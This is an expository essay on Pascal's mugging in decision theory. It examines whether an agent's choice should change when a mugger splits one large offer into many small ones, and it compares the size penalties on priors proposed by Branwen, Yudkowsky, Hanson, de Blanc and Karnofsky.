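# Splitting Pascal's mugging into small offers, and whether a choice should depend on how a sum is divided

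## The mugger's offer and what it means to split it

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for a small payment now and promises an enormous reward later. The promise is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that, by the usual calculation, even a tiny chance of it is worth the payment. Most people who hear the story think it would be absurd to pay, but it is hard to say which step of the calculation went wrong.

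One answer to Pascal's mugging is that the larger the promised reward, the less the agent should trust the promise. But a mugger who is refused one large demand can come back with thousands of small ones that add up to the same price and reward, each modest enough to earn a little trust. If the agent now pays, its choice seems to depend on how the mugger divided the sum. Is that a fault in the agent, and if so, what should it believe or do instead?

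### Expected value and the mugging

The usual way to evaluate a bet is to calculate its expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Gwern Branwen (2009), in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, gives the example of a fair coin that pays $6 on heads and costs $4 on tails. The expected value is half of $6 minus half of $4, or $1. Turning the bet down is worth $0, so an agent that goes by expected value takes it.

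The $1 is an average. No single flip pays that amount, but an agent that took the same bet a thousand times would end up with roughly $1,000. Long-run averages give an agent little reason to take a bet that pays off once in a quadrillion tries, but the modern case for the rule does not rest on them. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1986) point out in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the rule in 1944 from simple principles of rational choice that do not involve the long run. Their agent multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility, which measures how much the agent values that outcome and need not be an amount of money.

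Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gave the mugging its name. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. This notation compactly expresses very large numbers. 3^^3 is already about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is a further jump of the same kind.

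The number's compact notation matters because Yudkowsky had in mind an agent that follows a formal version of Occam's razor, on which the probability of a hypothesis depends on the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Each extra binary digit of program halves the probability, but a few more symbols can turn a large number into a vastly larger one, so the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built this way, lacking the human instinct to dismiss the stranger, might let the remote chance of 3^^^^3 deaths override everything else in its calculations.

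Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into a promise and told the story as a dialogue. The victim is Blaise Pascal, whose wager held that a chance of infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to live as a believer. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet tonight, the mugger will give him ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal refuses, but he admits there is perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance that the man is honest. The mugger then raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents.

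Pascal has a good answer. The wallet holds 10 livres, his 1-in-1,000 estimate was for a promise of 100 livres, and he thinks it much less likely that the mugger would deliver 20,000. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, a reply to Bostrom, remarks that the mugger does not object to this reasoning. Instead, the mugger switches from money to happy days of life. He claims to be a magician who can grant any finite number of them, and he asks how likely it is that he both has such powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion.

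That concession leads Pascal to hand over his wallet. He values its contents at one happy day, and he counts 2,000 happy days as exactly twice as good as 1,000, with no upper limit. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would therefore be a fair trade. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal an expected gain of 100 days, less the one he gives up. The calculation uses only finite quantities, so the doubts Pascal raises near the end about the mathematics of infinity do not help him.

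### Raising the promise, and trusting it less

Branwen strips the story down to its arithmetic. The agent gives the mugger a 1-in-a-quadrillion chance of keeping his word. The mugger asks for 20 and promises 100 quadrillion. The expected return is 100, the price is 20, and the agent expects to come out 80 ahead. (Branwen writes of money but means it as a stand-in for utility, so that each further unit is worth as much as the one before.)

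The argument also works with other figures. Suppose that before the agent hears the offer, it fixes the probability that the mugger will deliver at 1 in *n*. Then for any price *c*, a promise larger than *c* times *n* makes the deal look good. If the agent is more sceptical than the mugger guessed, he raises the promise until it accepts. This tactic is escalation, and he can raise the promise freely because he does not intend to deliver. He can repeat the tactic until the agent has no money left, or ask for something other than money. Branwen's examples include joining the mugger's cult and helping him to bomb some buildings.

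Escalation works because the probability stays the same while the promised reward grows. The obvious repair is to make the probability depend on the size of the promise, as Pascal tried to do in his first reply and as the economist Robin Hanson proposed in answer to Yudkowsky. An agent's prior is the probability it gives to a promise before it has any specific evidence about it. A size penalty is any rule that makes the prior fall as the promised reward grows.

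The expected return on a promise is the reward multiplied by the prior, so the effect of a larger promise depends on whether the reward grows faster than the prior falls. Branwen distinguishes three cases. In the table, the mugger multiplies his promise by 100, and each row gives a simple formula that behaves as described, where *R* is the reward.

| How the prior falls | Branwen's term | Example | Change in the prior | Change in the expected return |
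|---|---|---|---|---|
| More slowly than the reward grows | sublinear | 1/√*R* | divided by 10 | multiplied by 10 |
| Exactly as fast | linear | 1/*R* | divided by 100 | none |
| Faster | superlinear | 1/*R*² | divided by 10,000 | divided by 100 |

The middle row is the proportional prior. "Linear" is a slightly awkward name for it, since a graph of the prior against the reward is a falling curve. An agent with this prior expects the same return from every promise, whether it is for a thousand or a quadrillion.

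If the price is fixed, then, a slower penalty such as the square-root rule only delays the mugger, because the expected return still grows without limit as he raises his promise and eventually exceeds the price. The growth must be unlimited, since a return that levelled off below his price would never get him paid. Escalating gains him nothing under a proportional prior and makes his offer worse under a faster penalty, so escalation alone gives no reason to prefer the proportional prior to a faster one. Branwen looked for that reason in a different tactic, in which the mugger lowers the price and the promise together.

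### Twenty dollars, or two thousand cents

In the whole offer, a mugger asks for $20 and promises $2,000,000 in return. In the split offer, he asks for one cent 2,000 times and promises $1,000 for each cent, so the totals are the same. The prices come from Branwen, whose mugger asks either for a flat $20 or for a penny, mentioning that he will ask another 1,999 times. Branwen attaches no rewards to these prices, so the rewards here are illustrative. We also assume that every dollar is worth the same to the agent, so it cares about the second million as much as the first.

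An agent that goes by expected value should pay $20 for a promised $2,000,000 if it thinks the chance of delivery is better than 1 in 100,000. The same threshold applies to paying one cent for a promised $1,000. But the agent may give the two promises different priors, because a size penalty assigns a higher prior to the smaller one. Branwen objects that a faster penalty lets the agent refuse the $20 demand and yet pay it a penny at a time.

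The story leaves open whether the 2,000 promises must all be kept or all be broken. If a single fact settles them all, such as whether the mugger is a magician, then an agent that pays every cent ends up either $20 poorer or $1,999,980 richer, exactly as if it had accepted the whole offer. But if each promise has its own separate chance of being kept, there are results in between. For example, one kept promise out of 2,000 leaves the agent $980 ahead, which can't happen under the whole offer.

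### Two meanings of "the same choice"

Accepting a deal in one form and refusing it in another sounds plainly irrational. That reaction rests on two principles, one stronger than the other.

Description invariance is the principle that a choice should not depend on how a gamble is described, as long as the payoff in every state of the world stays the same. Tversky and Kahneman call it invariance, and the economist Kenneth Arrow called it "extensionality". Tversky and Kahneman consider it so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it, but people do violate it. In one study Tversky and Kahneman report, 18% of respondents preferred radiation to surgery for lung cancer when they read how many patients survive each treatment, and 44% did when they read the same statistics as numbers of deaths.

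Charity appeals are a more ordinary example. In *Periodic Pricing and Perceived Contract Benefits*, Atlas and Bartels (2018) asked 150 people online how likely they would be to make a donation, described to some as $1 a day and to others as $350 a year. In both versions, the charity would collect the money by automatic monthly deduction. The daily wording raised people's stated willingness to give by nearly half a standard deviation, even though $1 a day comes to $15 more over the year. If the annual figure were $365, the two appeals would describe the same contract, with the same sums leaving the same account on the same dates. Someone who would sign one but not the other would violate description invariance.

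Suppose instead that the charity offers no contract. A collector comes to the door every morning and asks for a dollar, and the householder can say yes or no each time. She would give the dollar on any morning if she considered it alone, but she would refuse a pledge of $365 for the year. She violates aggregation invariance, the stronger principle that an agent should accept a whole exactly when it would accept all the parts judged separately. She has not responded differently to two descriptions of one contract, because a year's pledge and a single morning's dollar are different things to agree to.

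Separate evaluation means judging each offer as if it were the only one, and joint evaluation means judging the total result of all of them. Economists call these narrow and broad bracketing, the terms used in *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999). Aggregation invariance requires the two methods to give the same answer. An agent using either method can satisfy description invariance, which requires only that it give the same answer whenever it faces the same gamble.

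It is easy to move from one principle to the other, as a well-known experiment shows. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to consider two decisions together. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000, and most took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Combined, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether you win or lose. Yet 73% chose the worse combination, and only 3% chose the better one. When the experimenters combined the options for them, people always chose the better combination.

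Tversky and Kahneman count this as a failure of invariance, like the one with the cancer statistics. In one sense it is, since the respondents faced the same four combinations in either format. But they went wrong by evaluating the two decisions separately, and the paper's two remedies have different consequences for the stronger principle, aggregation invariance. One is to add up all the outcomes before evaluating anything. An agent that does this satisfies description invariance and doesn't need aggregation invariance, because it never acts on its valuation of the parts. The other is to value every gamble at its expected amount. Evaluating the parts then gives the same answer as evaluating the total, as long as the probabilities stay fixed. The agent in the mugging already goes by expected value, but its probabilities change because the size penalty makes them depend on how much the mugger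 promises in a single offer.

Much of the dispute over splitting depends on which of these principles the objection relies on. Branwen complains that the agent's decision changes "just by changing some labels while leaving the aggregate utility alone". The word "labels" suggests that the objection relies on description invariance, which hardly anybody wants to give up. But a mugger who asks for a penny 2,000 times, rather than for $20 once, changes more than the label, because he gives the agent 2,000 chances to refuse. He collects the full sum only if the agent keeps judging each penny on its own.

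## The case for a prior that falls in proportion to the sum

Branwen had doubts about the proportional prior before he came to defend it. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, published in December 2009, he already thought that the agent's probability should depend on how much the mugger promises, but he was unhappy with the ways of arranging this. If the probability falls too slowly as the promise grows, some promise will be large enough to persuade the agent, even if the mugger doesn't know which one. If it falls in proportion, the agent expects the same benefit from every deal, which Branwen found "kind of strange". He wondered whether the probability should fall at some other rate for ordinary sums and switch to the proportional rate once the promise reaches the millions, or the total wealth of the earth.

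Branwen was not much surer in August 2010, when someone on an internet forum asked about progress on the problem. He replied that every other rate gets the agent into trouble when the mugger breaks up his offers. But he admitted that he had no deeper justification for the proportional rate, which looked to him like an arbitrary rule that happened to avoid a few problems. He had more or less given up on the essay. He later added arguments to it, largely from his forum posts and emails of around that time, and used them to firmly recommend that the prior decrease in simple proportion to the offer.

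### Why trust should not fall more slowly, or faster

Branwen treats the slower, proportional and faster falls as the only possibilities. A prior could also fall slowly over one range of rewards and quickly over another, as in his suggestion about the wealth of the earth. His arguments would then apply to each range separately.

An agent whose trust falls slowly as the promised reward grows cannot keep refusing. If it turns down one offer, the mugger "simply throws in a few exponentials and succeeds". Experience does not help such an agent much. Suppose its prior follows the inverse square root of the reward, and it halves its trust in all future promises after one is broken. The mugger only has to quadruple his promise to restore the expected return. Even if the agent revises its prior until every past offer looks like a bad deal, some larger offer will look like a good one.

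*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* has two versions of the story for the agent whose trust falls faster. One is the version with the 2,000 pennies. In the other, the mugger first promises too much, and the agent immediately rejects the offer because such a large reward brings a massive penalty. The mugger then splits the offer into a billion smaller ones that add up to the same reward. Each of these escapes most of the penalty, so the agent accepts them all.

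To illustrate how the agent comes to reverse its decision, suppose its prior is 100 divided by the square of the reward in dollars, and a mugger promises $100,000 for every dollar he asks for.

| | Price | Promised reward | Prior | Expected return | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole offer | $20 | $2,000,000 | 1 in 40 billion | 0.005 cents | refuse |
| Each of 2,000 small offers | 1 cent | $1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 cents | accept |

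After 2,000 payments, each of which it estimated to be a bargain, the agent has paid the $20 that it refused to pay all at once.

The agent in the billion-offer version can be exploited, but it comes to harm only if the mugger is a fraud. The objection to the agent in the penny version is that it is inconsistent, which would be a fault even if the mugger were honest. If the $20 deal is bad, the agent should have kept its pennies, and if the pennies were well spent, it should have paid the $20. Branwen relies on this second objection when he argues that the proportional prior is better than one that falls faster. He says he used the same reasoning, with a dice game in place of the mugger, against rules that treat very small probabilities as zero.

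### Lowering the whole curve

An agent whose prior falls faster than in proportion to the sum might try to protect itself by also trusting small promises less. Branwen considers an agent that assigns a 2% chance to receiving a promised dollar. It expects two cents in return, so it will pay a penny. Lowering that probability below 1% makes the agent refuse, but the mugger then makes 100 billion offers for fractions of a penny.

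An inverse-square prior shows why this works. Suppose the repair lowers the prior for a promised dollar to 0.9%. Halving the promise to 50 cents quadruples its prior to 3.6%. The mugger asks half a cent for it and the agent expects 1.8 cents back, so the deal looks good again.

Learning doesn't protect the agent either. Branwen imagines that the mugger collects on all 100 billion offers and disappears, and that the agent responds by halving its prior. The mugger can then return with offers half the size. With an inverse-square prior, the agent would trust each of these smaller promises twice as much as the original ones, even after the cut.

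The agent could instead cap the chance it gives any promise at 0.9%, however small the promise is. It would then refuse any promise of 100 times the price. But the mugger can offer better terms, such as a dollar for half a cent, which gives an expected return of 0.9 cents. He can do this against any cap above zero, as long as he can make the offers small enough. The agent would be safe only if it rejected muggings of every size, which Branwen suggested on the forum would be arbitrary. Unless the agent does that, he thought, a prior that falls faster gains it nothing.

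Another participant in the discussion doubted that splitting added anything new. The discussion was about a proposed "anti-mugging axiom", a condition that an agent's probabilities and values should satisfy to keep it safe from muggings. One way to satisfy it is to make probabilities shrink at least as fast as utilities grow. The participant thought that a set of smaller offers would imply a single statement combining them, and that this statement would itself violate the axiom. In the billion-offer story, the statement might be that the mugger will keep all his promises.

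Branwen took this as another way of making his own point that such an agent is vulnerable. But the reply also suggests a defence, because an agent that can recognise the aggregate statement can apply its size penalty to that rather than to each small promise. The participant worried that a clever mugger might be able to divide his offers so that finding the dangerous pattern would take an enormous amount of computation.

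### Consistently right, or consistently wrong

Branwen says that an agent with a proportional prior has neither weakness. It has no more reason to accept a large promise than a small one, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Branwen also writes that the expected utilities of the pieces add up to the same amount however the mugger divides an offer. The agent will therefore accept both the penny offer and the $20 offer or reject both, and so be "consistently right (or wrong)" about the mugger.

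Whether the agent accepts every mugging or none depends on a constant that measures how far it is prejudiced for or against muggings. With a constant of 1.1 it accepts them all, and with 0.9 it accepts none, because every offer looks like a losing deal from the start. These figures make most sense if the constant is the agent's expected return on each dollar the mugger asks for. At 0.9, the agent expects $18 for $20 and 0.9 cents for a penny, so it refuses both offers. At 1.1, it expects $22 and 1.1 cents, so it accepts both.

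On this reading, the two decisions always match. But a prior of exactly 1/*R* makes every promise worth the same amount whatever its price, so checking whether the proportional prior has the consistency Branwen claims takes some algebra.

Branwen also thought that splitting counted against a prior that falls more slowly than in proportion to the sum, because an agent with such a prior would refuse sensible offers once someone split them. He gave no example, and none is possible if the pieces keep the same ratio of reward to price, because any penalty for size makes a smaller promise more credible than a larger one.

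### What the agent learns from broken promises

Branwen admits that a bad constant could leave the proportional agent worse off than either of the others, but he still thinks it has the best prospects because it can learn from its mistakes. Each time the mugger fails to deliver, the agent lowers its constant, and once the constant falls to 1, the agent refuses. For example, if every broken promise halves the constant, an agent that starts at 1.1 pays once, and an agent that starts at 1,000 pays ten times.

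Once the agent has halved its constant, the mugger can't get around the change by varying the size of his offers, because the same constant applies to all of them. Branwen sees this as an advantage over the other two agents, which learn from each loss but can still be won over by a larger promise or a smaller instalment. He concludes that the proportional agent's losses are finite and that their limit depends on the constant's starting value. However, halving the constant only limits the number of payments, so the total loss also depends on how much the mugger asks for each time.

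The agent can also raise its constant in response to evidence. With a constant below 1, it would turn away even a mugger who really had magic powers, whom Branwen calls a "Dark Lord of the Matrix". But such a mugger could easily offer a little proof, and the agent would then accept his offer.

All this assumes that a broken promise is evidence against the next one. Earlier in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Branwen imagines a universe where it isn't. A perverse god controls most of the utility in existence and sends out muggers, exactly one of whom will deliver before the universe ends. Each failure makes it more likely that the next mugger will deliver, so an agent that believed the story would become easier to rob after each loss.

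Branwen thought this argument was weak because nothing guarantees that anyone will receive the reward, and for every story in which the odds improve over time, one can invent another in which they get worse. His reply works only if the two kinds of story are about equally credible, which he did not try to show. He could instead have appealed to ordinary experience, since people who have broken one promise are not usually more likely to keep the next.

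Repeated payments also give the agent a planning problem, because what it pays today affects what it will have and know tomorrow. Branwen returned to the mugging as a planning problem in a 2019 piece, "Solving Pascal's Mugging With Dynamic Programming", which is listed in the *'decision theory' directory* on his website. Dynamic programming is a method for planning a series of choices by working backwards from the last one. An agent that planned this way would consider the other 1,999 requests when deciding about the first penny, which none of the three agents in the original argument does.

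### Choosing which mistakes to make

In Bostrom's dialogue, the victim names a probability before he hears the final offer, but Branwen at first argued that no sensible number exists for an agent to use. A mugger might promise any of infinitely many sums, and probability can't be spread evenly over them, because any equal share above zero would add up to infinity.

Branwen went further and wrongly suggested that any infinite series of non-zero probabilities adds up to something absurd. The series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to exactly 1, as the probabilities of a set of rival possibilities should. Promises of different sizes are not rivals, so the chance that the mugger would keep a promise of $20 and the chance that he would keep one of $30 need not add up to any particular total. An agent could coherently give every promise the same chance of being kept, although it would then have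 no defence against escalation.

Branwen offers a better argument, in which the mugger might be a robot running any computer program. To know the chance that the mugger will pay, the agent has to know what fraction of all such programs would deliver after the agent accepts. If each program is rewritten so that it halts when it would have delivered and runs forever when it would have cheated, the agent needs to know what fraction of the rewritten programs halt. Branwen identifies this fraction with Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program will eventually halt, which no algorithm can compute in full. An agent can compute part of it, but will then make mistakes when the promised reward is very close to the break-even point.

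From this he first concluded that the agent should not name a probability in advance, but should let it depend on the details of the offer, including the payoff. That does not follow, because hearing the promised sum does not enable the agent to compute what an arbitrary program will do. The probability is as uncomputable after the offer as before. Someone on the forum raised the related objection that the argument would count equally against making any decision at all. The agent cannot refuse to decide, so it would still need a default choice, and the argument does not show how to choose one.

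Branwen answered that he took the argument to rule out perfect decisions, not all decisions. If every agent that a computer could run must have an imperfect prior, we have to choose which imperfections we want. He thought this might be the deeper justification he had been looking for. An agent with a proportional prior would be willing to lose a fixed amount to muggers. He suggested that a prior that fell faster would suit an agent unwilling to miss any genuine offer, and that one that fell more slowly would suit an agent unwilling ever to be fooled. He seems to have reversed these two, since large promises are least likely to fool the agent whose trust falls fastest. He added that the details needed some work.

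Another commenter pointed out that an agent seldom needs an exact probability. If a deal breaks even at a 10% chance of delivery, the agent can reject it knowing only that the real chance is lower. Branwen replied that the mugger could exploit any such limit. If the agent can establish only that the chance is no higher than 1%, the mugger multiplies his promise by 100, and the agent can no longer be sure that the deal is bad. The commenter answered, as Hanson had answered Yudkowsky, that a larger promise should also lower the probability.

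This exchange shows that the uncomputability argument does little to support the proportional prior. It gives a reason to expect mistakes, but no reason to think that trust should fall at any particular rate. To justify a proportional rate, Branwen has to return to what he says about splitting and learning.

### How long is the description of a large number?

Avoiding awkward results is a reason to adopt a prior, but not evidence that the prior is accurate. Branwen wanted an independent reason to divide the probability by the size of the reward. He looked for one in the fact that had worried Yudkowsky, that a number as large as 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write.

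Branwen suggests that those few symbols are an accident of notation. There are fewer short programs than possible outputs, so every language has short descriptions for some outputs and long ones for others, just as software for compressing pictures does badly with music. He mentions a 475-byte program by Fabrice Bellard that computes a prime number with more than two million digits. 3^^^^3 happens to have a short description in the usual language of mathematics, but in other languages it might take 3^^^^3 symbols or more to express.

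He then imagines averaging over all these languages. He suggests that for every language in which 3^^^^3 has a short description, there is another in which its description is correspondingly long, so the average length is 3^^^^3. A number's complexity would then equal its size, and scaling the prior down in proportion to the sum promised would no longer be ad hoc. Branwen presents this as an intuition and invites anyone with the formal skills to work it out properly.

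It is hard to see how the average would work. The infinitely many possible languages cannot all have equal weight, for the reason Branwen gave about whole numbers, so the result depends on which languages count for more. In a language that needed 3^^^^3 symbols to express 3^^^^3, even a translator for ordinary mathematical notation would have to be almost that long. Branwen says that such languages are as valid as ours, but he gives no reason why they should have enough weight to balance ours.

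Even if the average came out as he hopes, it would support the wrong prior. Under the version of Occam's razor that Yudkowsky had in mind, each extra binary digit of program halves the probability. If it took *n* digits to describe a reward of *n*, the prior would be 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls far faster than 1/*n*. A reward of 20 would have a prior of about one in a million. This is an extreme case of the faster fall that Branwen rejects, and a mugger could easily exploit an agent with such a prior by asking for pennies.

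A proportional prior comes instead from the ordinary way of writing numbers. In binary, a number *n* has about log₂ *n* digits, and halving the probability once for each digit gives roughly 1/*n*. One million, for example, has 20 binary digits, and halving 20 times gives a probability of about one in a million. Most numbers have no description much shorter than their binary form, but 3^^^^3 does, and the mugger can choose to promise such a number.

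## Other reasons to trust a promise less the larger it is

Writers other than Branwen have based penalties for large promises on how few people can hold great power, how long a hypothesis takes to describe, and how unreliable estimates are. These reasons suggest whether an agent should penalise each promise separately or the total of what the mugger has promised so far and what he has said he will promise next. If the agent penalises the total, the mugger gains nothing by splitting his offer.

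### Few people can decide the fate of many

Robin Hanson's 2007 reply to Yudkowsky was about how unusual the agent's position would be if the mugger's story were true. Branwen's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* illustrates this with a threat to harm 20 quadrillion people. If the threat is real, one passer-by may be able to affect more people than Napoleon, Stalin and Mao put together. The other 20 quadrillion people have no such mugger, so the chance of being the person who meets one is something like 1 in 20 quadrillion.

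Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, calls this a leverage penalty and supports it with a counting argument. He allows that up to ten occasions might settle how a person's life goes, and that up to ten people might share the responsibility each time, so at most 100 people help decide any one person's fate. A population of *N* then has at most 100*N* pairs of a decider and a person affected. Anyone who decides the fate of *X* people is the decider in *X* of these pairs, so at most 100*N*/*X* people can do so, and a randomly chosen person has at most a 100/*X* chance of being one of them. In a population of a trillion, for example, at most 100 million people could each decide the fate of a million.

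Like a proportional prior, this caps the value of the mugger's offer. The offer is worth at most 100 lives, however many he promises to save.

The count also applies to a split offer. With 100*N* pairs to share among *N* people, the average person decides the fate of at most 100 others over their whole life. Suppose the mugger offers to save 2 million people for $20, or 1,000 people for each of 2,000 cents. An agent that considers one cent alone could give the promise a chance as high as 1 in 10. Each cent would then be worth up to 100 lives and the series up to 200,000, which is 2,000 times the limit of 100. But a mugger who announces the whole series is claiming that the agent can decide 2 million fates, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 20,000. If the promises are either all true or all false, each cent is worth at most a twentieth of a life, and all 2,000 are worth at most 100 lives,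 the same limit as for the whole offer.

In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the victim makes the offer smaller. The victim is an agent that gives a 1-in-3^^^3 chance to a promise to save 3^^^3 lives for $5, so it expects to save one life. It asks whether the mugger would save one five-hundredth as many for a penny. The agent considers the smaller promise 500 times as credible, so it still expects to save one life, and it pays the penny instead.

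Yudkowsky's remedy is a second penalty, for complexity. This roughly works here, because specifying "divided by 500" takes about nine extra binary digits, and each digit halves the promise's credibility, making it 512 times less credible. But the mugger could divide both the price and the promise by a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros). That takes few extra digits to specify, and the smaller offer would again be far better value. A simpler defence against repeated offers is for the agent to keep a running total of the lives promised. By the 500th penny that total is 3^^^3, so the agent should still expect to have saved only one life.

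### Can evidence overcome the leverage penalty?

Branwen objected that the penalty makes it hard to believe in ordinary influence. Anything we do about global warming could affect billions or trillions of people not yet born, so we would have to start by putting our chance of doing anything about it at perhaps one in a trillion.

Evidence can overcome a low prior, however. For Branwen's one in a trillion, the evidence must double the odds about 40 times. Yudkowsky considers a much more extreme case, in which the hundred billion humans who have ever lived are responsible for 10<sup>80</sup> future centuries of life. The prior chance of being in such a position is about 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>, which takes about 226 doublings to overcome. The agent can get that much evidence by looking around the room, as long as hardly anyone else in the universe has the same experiences.

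Some promises are too large for any evidence to make them believable. The "Muggle" of Yudkowsky's title refuses to believe that he can save a googolplex of lives, even after the mugger tears a burning hole in the sky. A googolplex is 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros. By Yudkowsky's generous estimate, nothing a person could see in a century would multiply the odds by more than 1 followed by 10<sup>26</sup> zeros. The Muggle, a physicist, also rejects a colleague's simple equations for dark energy, although they fit all the data. He rejects them because, if they were true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, and we would now be deciding whether those people ever live. This is a serious fault in his reasoning, since what people could do with a law of physics is not evidence against it.

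Yudkowsky noticed that such an agent might still pay. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying, the agent's probability rises from 1/*X* to a billion/*X*, and it expects to save a billion lives. So it pays the $5 even though it is still almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky found this suspicious. He would prefer the agent to conclude that its prior was wrong, but only after it has seen the evidence. He admits that this is logically incoherent, but excuses it because no real agent can work out everything its beliefs imply.

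Critics reply that the agent loses this excuse once it has imagined the scene. Suppose it gives a one-in-a-trillion chance to seeing the sky open like this, and knows that it would then give the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of being honest. Its probability today that the mugger is honest must be at least one in a quadrillion, far larger than 1 in 3^^^3. The critics seem right, so someone who knows that a hole in the sky would change their mind does not really apply the leverage penalty to the largest promises.

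The counting argument also works only for a finite population. In an endless line of people, the first person could decide the fate of the first million, the second person the fate of the next million, and so on. Everyone would then decide a million fates without any fate having more than one decider. Branwen thought a theory of rational choice should not depend on whether cosmologists conclude that the universe is infinite. Yudkowsky suspected that any problem here came from infinity.

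The argument also doesn't apply equally well to every kind of reward. Bostrom's mugger promises happy days to Pascal alone, so there is no large group of people to count. Yudkowsky says we can count events instead of people. The argument might then apply to an extremely long life, since few moments can determine a quadrillion later ones, but it would not apply to one moment of pleasure a quadrillion times as intense as usual.

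### Short descriptions of enormous rewards

The complexity penalty alone cannot guarantee that an action has a well-defined expected utility. Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations. These probabilities may shrink as quickly as one likes, provided that a computer could calculate a lower bound for them from the hypotheses' programs. De Blanc proves that if the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of an untried action does not converge, meaning that the sum of each hypothesis's probability times its utility never settles on a value.

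To prove this, de Blanc lists all programs in order and records the largest number that any of the first *n* produces. This record exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many *n*, so it also exceeds 1 divided by the probability of the corresponding hypothesis for infinitely many *n*. For each such *n*, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen and then delivers a utility at least as large as the record. Its probability multiplied by its utility is at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge. A computable utility function therefore gives convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded.

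The agent therefore has this problem even before a mugger makes an offer. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and has to compare whole policies. If its utility depends on what it perceives and has no computable upper limit, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. De Blanc suggests that bounding the utility function may be the simplest solution, but the agent could also consider fewer hypotheses.

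In the 2009 version, a hypothesis is a complete rule for how the world responds to everything the agent does. A world in which the mugger pays $1,000 for each of 2,000 cents is one hypothesis, and its program can use a loop instead of describing every payment. Counting to 2,000 takes about 11 binary digits. The agent therefore applies the complexity penalty to the whole series, so the mugger can't escape it by dividing his offer. He can also increase his promise enormously while adding almost no complexity, so he doesn't need to divide it.

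Yudkowsky combines the two penalties partly to get around this problem. With the leverage penalty alone, a 1/*X* chance of saving *X* lives adds 1 to the expected number of lives saved, a 1/(*X* + 1) chance of saving *X* + 1 lives adds another 1, and the sum grows without limit. Multiplying each term by a complexity penalty makes the sum converge. De Blanc's theorem does not apply, because the leverage penalty depends on how much a program produces, and no computer can work out in advance a limit on that for every program. Yudkowsky nevertheless calls the problem "wide-open".

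In 2007, Yudkowsky also considered penalising hypotheses that require a lot of computing time or memory. Saving 2,000 groups of simulated people takes about as much computing as saving them all at once, so this penalty too would depend on the total. But Yudkowsky doubted that explanations are less likely to be true if they need a lot of computing, since we might then have to conclude that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop.

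### Why a rough estimate deserves less weight

Holden Karnofsky's argument in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, needs no assumptions about simulated worlds. It starts from how sensible people read reviews. A restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The fewer the reviews, the closer our estimate should stay to what we expect of an average restaurant.

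Karnofsky treats the value of an action in the same way. Suppose experience suggests that the values of your actions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that a new action is worth *X*, with an error whose standard deviation is *s*. Weighting the mean and the estimate by the inverse of their variances (their squared standard deviations) gives a combined estimate of *X*/(1 + *s*²). If the estimate is so rough that *s* is as large as *X*, this becomes *X*/(1 + *X*²).

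A claim of 10 then has an adjusted value of 10/101, or about 0.1, and a claim of 100 has an adjusted value of about 0.01. Once a claim exceeds 1, increasing it makes the offer less attractive. If the agent instead assumed only that the mugger was 99.99% likely to be wrong, the mugger could still persuade it by promising more. Under the adjustment, a large claim backed by good evidence keeps most of its value. With an error of only 0.1, a claim of 10 is still worth 9.9.

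For rough claims, however, trust falls faster than the promise grows, the kind of penalty Branwen attacked. Suppose the mugger claims that paying him would do 100 units of good, then divides this into 100 offers of 1 unit each.

| How the agent evaluates the claims | Adjusted value of paying for everything |
|---|---|
| One claim of 100 | 0.01 |
| 100 claims of 1, each with its own separate error | 50 |
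| 100 claims of 1, all with the same error | 0.99 |

The second row shows the result of evaluating each claim separately, which gives each an adjusted value of 1/(1 + 1), or one half. But all the claims come from one man, and if he is exaggerating about the first, he is probably exaggerating about the rest. Karnofsky himself says that several estimates support one another only to the extent that they are unrelated.

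The third row takes this into account. If the agent regards the payments as 100 unrelated actions, their total value has a prior variance of 100, while the mugger's claim about the total has an error variance of 10,000. The claim therefore gets a weight of 100/10,100, which reduces the estimated total from 100 to 0.99. The estimate would fall to 0.01 only if the agent counted all the payments as one action. That seems reasonable when they go to the same person on the same terms, but the formula does not require it. Karnofsky admits that the choice of comparison class is open to debate.

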